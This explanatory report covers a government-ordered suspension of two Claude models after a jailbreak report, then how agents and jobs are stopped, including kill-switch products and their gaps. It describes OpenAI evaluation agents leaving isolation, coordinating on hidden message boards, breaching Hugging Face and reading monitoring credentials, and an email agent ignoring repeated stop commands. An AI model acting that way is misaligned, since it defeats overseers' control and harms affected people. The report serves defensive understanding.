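Suppose a provider finds that a small firm is using its model to write phishing emails, and suspends the firm's account. Requests from the firm's programs immediately fail. But an employee could open a new account that afternoon with a different email address and card, or buy access from a reseller that doesn't vet its customers. If the firm also has an account on Bedrock, AWS would have to suspend that one too. The firm could also switch to a rival's model, or download an open-weight model, which no provider can cut off.

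The firm still loses time and money because of the ban, and it may lose work stored in the old account. The provider can make it harder for the firm to return by looking for accounts that share a card, a device or a distinctive pattern of requests with the banned one. Each of these signals can also match innocent people, such as colleagues who pay with the same company card, so a provider that searches more widely will also cut off more customers who have done nothing wrong.

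## What happened when two Claude models were withdrawn from every customer in one evening?

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, to comply with an order from the US government. It had released both models three days earlier, and many companies had already built Fable 5 into their products. Their public notices, one developer's log and press reports show fairly closely how the evening unfolded. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), four hours ahead of Washington, so the later events fall on 13 June.

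### From Amazon's report to the order

The order came after Amazon researchers found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior administration officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

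Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 17:00 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. That deadline would have passed at 18:30 with both models still in service. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that the government had not mentioned such a threat before.

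David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that weekend that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort. The Anthropic source agreed that Amodei had spoken with the administration, but said those conversations came after the government had announced it would impose the controls. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and it did not do so voluntarily. The accounts conflict on how long the company had to consider the request, and most of the people giving them are unnamed.

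At 21:21, Anthropic received an export control directive, which the US normally uses to keep goods and technology from foreign buyers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Nolan described it as the first time the US had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

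### The evening, hour by hour

At 00:50, Anthropic posted a notice on its status page headed "We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5". Two monitoring services, IsDown (2026) and Pulsetic, hold copies with that time under the same title. But at 01:01 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code.

Willison then ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through the API about once a minute. Willison (2026) published the end of the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The 36th attempt got a reply at 01:57, and the 37th failed at 01:59, 69 minutes after Anthropic's notice.

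This log is the only precise measurement of the cut-off, and it covers one account on one route. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, although Axios also put the loss of access at about 02:00. The remaining times in the table show when companies published notices, not necessarily when they stopped serving the model. There is a copy of Amazon Bedrock's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Copies of later notices from the workspace application Notion and the web-hosting company Netlify are in Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), respectively.

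| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 17:00 | Government gives Anthropic 90 minutes, by the company's account | 4 h 21 min before |
| 21:21 | Anthropic receives the directive | – |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic posts its status notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 01:01 | Willison still has Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code | 3 h 40 min |
| 01:26 | Amazon Bedrock posts its notice | 4 h 5 min |
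| 01:57 | Willison's last successful API request | 4 h 36 min |
| 01:59 | Willison's first failed API request | 4 h 38 min |
| 03:04 | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 08:25 | Netlify reports that requests for Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, also announced a suspension in an editor's note added to its launch post (GitHub, 2026). The note is dated 12 June, with no time of day.

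The four and a half hours between the order and Willison's first error don't reliably show how quickly Anthropic can switch a model off, because the company also had to read the letter, decide how to comply, write a public statement and contact its cloud partners in that time. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when its engineers began the shutdown. If they started when the status notice went up, the change took 69 minutes to reach Willison's account. But they may have started earlier, or chosen in advance to cut access at about 02:00.

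The models stayed in service for nine hours after the 17:00 call in which, by Anthropic's account, the government demanded their removal. For almost half of that time, there was no written order.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too

An API key identifies an account, not a person. The account may belong to a firm with employees of many nationalities, or to a downstream provider such as Notion that sends requests for its own users. Blocking by location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign citizens living in the United States. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of everyone using each key, and make its downstream providers do the same.

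Anthropic later explained that it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* called the global switch-off the "path of least resistance", which is slightly weaker than Anthropic's claim that it had no choice. Mythos 5 had only a few vetted users, and Anthropic might eventually have confirmed which of them employed only Americans. But it could hardly have done so on a Friday evening, and any mistake would have breached a federal order.

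The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. Such controls could let companies comply with a similar order while cutting off fewer people, but the companies would first have to collect identity documents from many users.

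At least one copy of Fable 5 was almost certainly running for government tests while customers had no access. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the model's original safeguards and the new ones that Anthropic developed after the order. Anthropic did not mention in either of its posts whether its American employees also kept using the models.

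### What users and downstream providers saw

Willison's failed request returned error 404, as a request to a retired model would. The error message listed Fable 5 as unavailable, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement. A program that read only the error code would miss this information, though a person could act on it at once.

Applications that could already switch models were not necessarily protected. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces had noted that some of Anthropic's software kits include code that switches to another model after a refusal. But the withdrawal produced an error rather than a refusal, so an application that switched only after refusals would probably have stopped working.

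GitLab, another company that hosts programmers' projects, had to change its own software. Its incident ticket, *Duo* (2026), records that everyone who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's Agentic Chat got an error, and that these failures kept error rates high across the services behind the chat. Engineers deployed a fix that removed the model from two services, but users still had to pick a different model by hand.

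Notion spared some of its users that step by moving Custom Agents that had been using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It also removed Fable 5 from the personal agent. The Custom Agents kept working, but on a model their owners had not chosen. Netlify and Vercel, which run gateways that give developers access to many companies' models through one service, did not switch their customers to another model. Netlify reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said that the company did not know "if or when" access would return, and that customers could use other Anthropic models in the meantime.

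Once the endpoint refused requests, Fable 5 stopped working in these companies' products whether or not they had done anything, as GitLab's errors show. Their notices played no part in the withdrawal. Netlify posted its notice more than six hours after Willison's first error and described failures that had already begun. It marked the notice "resolved" on 15 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere, so a reader who relied on that word would have wrongly concluded that the model was available again.

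All this was easier because Fable 5 had been in service for such a short time. Every customer had been using something else a week earlier, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Still, some organisations had adopted it quickly. Nolan reported that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the switch-off.

### Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and agents at work

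Amazon left a clearer record of the withdrawal than the other two big cloud companies. It said in a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The withdrawal on Bedrock therefore depended on Amazon carrying out the request. Amazon did not say in the notice when it finished.

Google Cloud launched Fable 5 on 9 June (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). Its release notes list the launch but not the model's withdrawal or return. The best evidence that Google's customers lost access comes from Anthropic, which promised on 30 June to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". They must therefore have lost it by then, very probably on the night of 12 June, although no public record gives the hour.

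The same promise shows that Fable 5 was off on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. Microsoft announced on 29 June that Claude was generally available there, but Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted that the offer excluded Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foundry runs Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so here too the model was outside Anthropic's own data centers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 across its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. According to a consultant's account in HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), the order also affected some access in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

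The hardest part to reconstruct is what happened to the agents customers were running. Microsoft had promoted Fable 5 for long, unattended work, including software projects that "stretch across days and stages", and offered it in Foundry Agent Service, where customers run agents. GitHub offered it in a cloud agent. Some agents were probably in the middle of a task when access ended. They might have stopped with an error, retried, or continued on a substitute model, depending on the software around them.

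Notion's switch to Opus 4.8 is the only documented case of agents continuing under a stated rule. GitHub's note covers "all GitHub Copilot experiences", which includes the cloud agent, but does not describe what happened to unfinished tasks. No company's notice mentions half-edited files or programs an agent had already launched.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The officials' concern makes most sense given what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could therefore be more dangerous than using the same method on a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they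 did not reach the level of Mythos.

Officials may also have feared that the jailbreak was already in use. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

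Anthropic argued that the technique had not given access to any dangerous ability. Its statement of 12 June described the prompts as essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a post on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic ran the same tasks on less capable models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

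Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask when looking for flaws in their own systems.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have got from Fable 5 by developing the technique further. On that point, Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of testing before launch by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also says the CAISI researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards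 were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic objected to the process as well. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and that the government had not objected. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases, because no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

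A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique, but that took up to 18 days, and only a pause could have met a 90-minute deadline.

Early reports also confused two jailbreaks. The Next Web attributed the order to one that a well-known jailbreaker had published on X on 10 June. Anthropic's later post and Axios's reporting both trace the order to Amazon's report, which makes the public jailbreak an unlikely trigger.

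### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. MeriTalk, a publication covering government technology, said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The two sides could agree on a short list of known users before they agreed on safeguards for the general public.

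The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

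The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic reported blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so for a while after the return, some ordinary coding work went to the substitute customers had used during the suspension.

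Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given the two sides in June something more specific to discuss than whether the jailbreak was "narrow", though it might not have settled their argument.

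Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own applications and API on 1 July, about 18 days after it was withdrawn. Some web pages wrongly date its return to 18 June. On 23 June, The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) still described Anthropic as explaining the suspension, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported the restoration on 1 July.

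Downstream providers then restored access at different times. GitHub announced on 1 July that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot, according to a copy of its post at TraeAI (2026). Notion closed its incident at 22:08 that day. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry waited a little longer. Cyrus' *When is Fable coming back?*, written for users of an agent product that depends on Claude, had warned that services might not return at the same time. Cyrus kept Opus 4.8 as its default until Fable 5 was working end to end.

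## How are running agents and background jobs stopped?

Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, keeps every agent from taking another step with it. Stopping one agent while the model stays in service usually takes several actions. The model, the loop that calls it, and the agent's machine, credentials, scheduled tasks and any helper agents are separate, and different companies may run them. A command that stops one may not affect the others.

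### Cancelling work at the provider

OpenAI says that cancelling a background job twice is harmless, so an operator who is unsure whether the first attempt got through can send the command again. The returned status may not be final, though. In July 2025, a developer on Microsoft Learn described cancelling a long GPT-4.1 job within a second of starting it. The status was "cancelled", but a few minutes later it had changed to "completed" and the full answer was available. This is a single report, so it is unclear how often this happens.

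Providers also accept batches, which are files of requests that they process within 24 hours at half the usual price. OpenAI's *Batch API* takes up to 50,000 requests per batch, and Anthropic's *Batch processing* takes up to 100,000. When a customer cancels a batch at OpenAI, the batch's status is "cancelling" for up to ten minutes while the requests in progress finish. The customer receives and pays for the results completed by then, according to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*.

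Anthropic's process is similar, but its documentation gives no maximum wait. The final status is "ended", as it is for a batch that ran to completion, so the customer has to check the individual results to see which requests the cancellation prevented. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* warns that the system may complete requests it cannot interrupt, so the cancellation may not prevent any. Most batches finish within an hour, so a customer who notices a problem late may have little left to cancel.

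A batch usually produces only text, which has no effect until another program reads it. If that program sends refunds or edits a website, stopping the program may be more urgent than cancelling the batch.

### Interrupting a hosted agent

Customers who run agents on Anthropic's servers can send an interrupt to stop them. The command returns as soon as Anthropic has queued it, which may be before the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the model stops writing at once, but the interrupt may take effect later if the agent's tools are running. In a session with several agents, an interrupt goes to all of them unless the customer names one (Anthropic).

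The interrupt does not end any workflow runs the agent has open. Anthropic advises the customer either to message the agent to stop them or to wait until they finish. The first option is a poor safeguard when the model is misbehaving, because it depends on the model following an instruction. Archiving or deleting the session might end an open run or fail with an error.

A stop button in a chat application may not stop the agent directly. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, when a user clicks the button in the workplace messaging service, Slack notifies the agent's developer, whose software must then stop the work. If the developer hasn't set up the software to receive that notice, Slack shows the user a loading indicator that cannot be clicked.

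### Stopping programs and machines

On Linux and macOS, an operator can stop a program with one of two signals. SIGTERM is a request to exit. The program can first save its files and close its connections, but it can also ignore the request. With SIGKILL, the operating system ends the program without giving it a chance to respond, which can leave a file half written. Neither signal automatically stops other programs that the program has started, so if an operator kills an agent's loop, a script the loop launched may keep running.

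Many companies run their software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and manage them with Kubernetes. When an operator deletes a pod (a group of one or more containers), Kubernetes normally sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period and then sends SIGKILL to any processes still running. The default grace period is 30 seconds, and operators can make it much longer for programs that need more time to finish.

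Companies use Kubernetes to keep a set number of copies of a program running, so when an operator deletes one copy, Kubernetes starts a replacement. To stop the program, the operator has to reduce the required number to zero. If a server has lost contact with the Kubernetes control plane, the pods (program copies) on it may keep running, and a forced deletion removes them from Kubernetes' records without confirming that they have stopped.

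OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a similar recovery feature. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, its helper agents can resume after a restart interrupts them, in some cases even after a forced kill, but they do not resume after an explicit stop command. Restarting the computer can therefore be a less reliable way to stop them than typing "/stop" in the chat.

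That command cancels the agent's current work, clears its queue and stops its active helpers, then reports how many helpers it stopped and how many it could not stop. Other software can send a narrower abort command, which reaches the helpers only if it names a particular run. Neither command stops programs that the agent deliberately started in the background. By default, each agent may have five active helpers at once, and helpers may start their own down to a fifth level. Those two limits alone would allow 3,905 helpers under a single agent.

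### Schedules and credentials

Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because nothing is running when the operator looks. In Claude Code, whether a repeating task keeps running depends on how the user set it up. A task tied to a session stops when the user closes the terminal, but Claude Code can restore it when the user resumes the session. If the user has moved the session to the background, a repeating task continues without a terminal. Anthropic makes repeating tasks tied to a session expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten one can run. A "routine" runs on Anthropic's cloud and, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, keeps working when the user's laptop is closed.

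When a background session is waiting for its next scheduled step, pressing Ctrl+C twice disconnects the user but leaves the loop active. To stop the loop, the user has to press Esc before disconnecting.

Operators can cancel some credentials faster than others. If a service looks up a key in its own records at each request, deleting the key takes effect almost immediately. Many services instead accept self-contained tokens, often in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT). Each token contains its holder's identity, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. A service can check the signature quickly because it doesn't have to contact the issuer, but without that contact, a token the issuer has revoked still works until it expires.

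Issuers limit this problem by making such tokens last only minutes or hours. They may also give the agent a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal but doesn't cancel the current access token. To stop the agent immediately, the operator has to block the token or the agent's account at each service the agent uses. Replacing the issuer's signing key would also work once every service stopped trusting the old key, but it would invalidate everyone else's tokens too.

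### A hypothetical stop at 16:00

Suppose a shop has an agent handling a product recall, and at 16:00 the owner discovers that the agent is working from the wrong list of products.

The agent's loop runs on a rented server. The agent has sent 10,000 customer messages to its AI provider as a batch, of which 6,000 are finished, 200 are in progress and 3,800 are waiting. On the same server, a script is changing two customer records a second and has 6,000 records left. On another server, a helper agent emails one customer a minute. A task on the provider's cloud will start a new agent at 02:00, with its own credentials. The script and the helper share a one-hour token issued at 15:40, which the shop's database and email service accept without checking with the issuer.

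| Action | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Close the chat window | Nothing | Everything |
| Interrupt the main agent | The main agent's next step | Batch, script, helper and 02:00 task |
| Shut down the main agent's server | Main agent and script | Batch, helper and 02:00 task |
| Cancel the batch | The 3,800 waiting requests | Up to 200 requests for as long as ten minutes, and everything outside the batch |
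| Revoke the token at its issuer | Renewal of the token | Everything, though the script and helper lose access at 16:40 |
| Block the token at the database and email service | The script's changes and the helper's emails | Main agent, batch and 02:00 task; the script and helper also keep running, without access |
| Disable the key the main agent and helper use to call the model | Both agents' next steps | Script, 02:00 task and possibly the batch |
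| Delete the 02:00 task | Tonight's new agent | Everything already running |

Revoking the token at its issuer sounds decisive, but on its own it would let the script make 4,800 of its 6,000 remaining changes before 16:40, and the helper would send 40 emails. The owner should start with the parts that do the most harm per minute, and should stop the main agent before its script, since it might notice that the script has died and start another. That gives the following order:

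1. Block the token at the database and the email service.
2. Revoke it at the issuer, so that neither agent can renew it.
3. Interrupt the main agent.
4. Stop the helper, then kill the script.
5. Cancel the batch.
6. Delete the 02:00 task.
7. Check the running programs, the batch results and the database log, and look again after 02:00.

If each action takes two minutes, the harmful changes end at 16:02, after 240 wrong records and two emails. Suppose the owner instead starts with the batch, waits ten minutes for confirmation, interrupts the main agent, kills the script and then stops the helper. The script would change 1,920 records before it stops at 16:16, and the helper would send 18 emails before it stops at 16:18. If the services cannot block a token, the best the owner can do is interrupt the main agent by 16:02, kill the script by 16:04 and stop the helper by 16:06, which would allow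 480 changes and six emails.

The 02:00 task comes late in the order only because it is ten hours away, and it would be much more urgent at 01:55. The owner should keep a working key for the AI provider until the batch is cancelled, because the cancel command needs one.

### An agent in a researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identified as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", couldn't stop OpenClaw from clearing out her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit within what the model can read at once. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) republished, OpenClaw lost her original instruction during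 compaction.

A screenshot of the chat shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. One, labelled a "nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer where it was running.

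Yue could reach the chat from her phone, but not the program behind it. OpenClaw's developers soon made it easier to stop the agent from the chat. Test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" to the phrases that abort a task, along with the exact message "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the wording is so close to hers that her case probably prompted the change. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also lists "stop don't do anything".

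The phrase must be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would not trigger the abort. By default, OpenClaw passes such a message to the model as guidance before its next step, and the model might not follow it. Users can change this default so that any new message aborts the current task.

Some accounts of the incident go beyond what Yue reported. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, both put the loss at hundreds of emails. Her republished posts give no number. The OECD entry also describes the agent as ignoring her rule, whereas Yue said the rule had dropped out of the conversation. If she was right, stating the rule more firmly at the start might not have helped. A credential that let the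 agent read email but not move or delete it would still have applied after the compaction.

### Products sold as kill switches

Software companies now sell tools for stopping agents from one place. MuleSoft, part of the business software company Salesforce, offers one called Agent Kill Switch. It works at a gateway that carries requests from a company's agents to AI models. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the system flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. An employee reviews the flag and can then quarantine the agent, and the gateway then refuses the agent's requests.

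MuleSoft says in its marketing that operators can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer organisation, and can either let work in progress finish or cut it off at once. The company says it also revokes the agent's tokens, so the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

The documentation describes a narrower tool, which works only on gateways that customers manage themselves and only where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy to the route the agent uses. The gateway recognises an agent by an identifier in its JWT, which must exactly match the blocked identifier. An agent that used a separate key to call a model provider directly would bypass the gateway. In the shop example, quarantine would stop the main agent at its next step if its requests passed through a protected route. The helper might need a separate block if it had its own identifier.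 The script would keep running because it doesn't call a model, and the provider might continue processing a batch it had already accepted. Revoking tokens would stop the script immediately only if the database checked for revocation.

The switch also depends on someone noticing the problem. If an administrator sets no detection rules, the system flags nothing. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and kind of problem. MuleSoft requires a person to confirm each quarantine, which protects useful agents from false alarms but takes time. OpenAI, which had to halt its own research agents in July 2026, is aiming for fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

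ServiceNow, another business software company, uses the same term differently. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that detects when a trigger keeps starting agents on the same records and can disable the trigger before it runs up more charges. An agent stuck partway through a task may need other measures. A post on ServiceNow Community tells administrators to end certain running jobs by name and then cancel stuck tasks in a separate table.

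### Stopping an action and undoing it

MuleSoft advertises that its "Restore" command returns an agent to the state it was in before the stop, with "no manual data repairs required". That can be true of the agent, but restoring it doesn't reverse what it did to other systems. In the shop example, the owner can correct the 240 wrong records if the database kept the old values. The two emails have already gone out, so the owner can only send a correction. The batch results are harmless if nobody has used them, though the shop still pays for them.

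Yue may have been able to recover the deleted email, since the visible commands moved it to the trash, and mail services usually let users restore messages from there for a limited time.

A forced stop can make the repair harder. If an operator kills a script after it has charged a customer but before it has recorded the payment, the company's records will be wrong, and the script's own log may not include its last action. SIGTERM gives a well-written program the chance to finish both steps. But a 30-second grace period would let the shop's script alter another 60 records if it ignored the signal and still had access.

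Until the repairs are finished, archiving the agent's session is better than deleting it. On Anthropic's service, archiving blocks new instructions but keeps the session's history. Deleting the session permanently removes the record of events, the agent's isolated workspace and the files it produced there, so the company could lose the best evidence of what it needs to repair. The agent's configuration and stored credentials remain after deletion, and someone could use them to start the agent again.

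## How long did OpenAI take to stop its own misbehaving agents?

The agents that OpenAI had to stop in July 2026 were running in internal evaluations. The company was using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. Between 8 and 13 July, agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

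According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, responders began stopping the agents about five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July. They shut down the last checkpoint they found from the research model's family ten days after that alert. But OpenAI had received an earlier alert on 27 June, 22 days before it began stopping the agents, and its on-call staff had let the evaluation continue.

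### The alerts before the halt

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. In May, some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

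On 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice in its report. People who run hacking tests expect agents to probe their surroundings, so the activity may have looked like the test working as intended. Agents had already gained administrator rights over Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, but responders didn't find evidence of this until 5 July.

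By then the agents had overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI responded quickly to the compromised service, but its response did not address the model. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. The research model had also been in training while the board and the internet connection were available, and OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board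 by that afternoon.

OpenAI had therefore approved the restart based on an incomplete account of what had gone wrong. Its staff had closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found others within about a day.

### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

Hugging Face acted before OpenAI knew anything was wrong there. Its records show about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's secondary account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Activity peaked at 7,677 actions on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

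Part of that fall has no public explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimated that 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. In the web version of the report, published by Redwood Research, they judged that an outside process had probably killed the agents, because there was no sign that so many were about to exhaust their computing budgets together. They don't know what that process was, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it, so the largest drop in the number of attacking agents may have had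 nothing to do with efforts to contain them.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the paths the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also had the cloud company Modal shut the agents out of a Modal customer's environment that they had been using as a base. Hugging Face's analysts had first tried to study the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model on their own hardware.

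Hugging Face could do all this without knowing whose agents they were, but it could only cut off their access, because the agents were running at OpenAI. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least one assumed the errors meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks instead.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

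### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

Three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's systems raised the alert that led to the halt. All times in the table are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool reports unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server outside their container | 3 h 56 min |
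| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI's security while the company was responding. They read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, though OpenAI does not report that the agents tried.

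OpenAI doesn't explain what took five and a half hours. The alert concerned accounts and didn't directly indicate that an evaluation was behind it, so responders first had to find the source. The timing may also have mattered, because the alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come on weekends.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. By then, OpenAI had already begun stopping the evaluation because of what the agents were doing to its own network. Without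 that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents with the attack.

### Ten days to finish the halt

| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | New runs, and whatever the agents had left behind |
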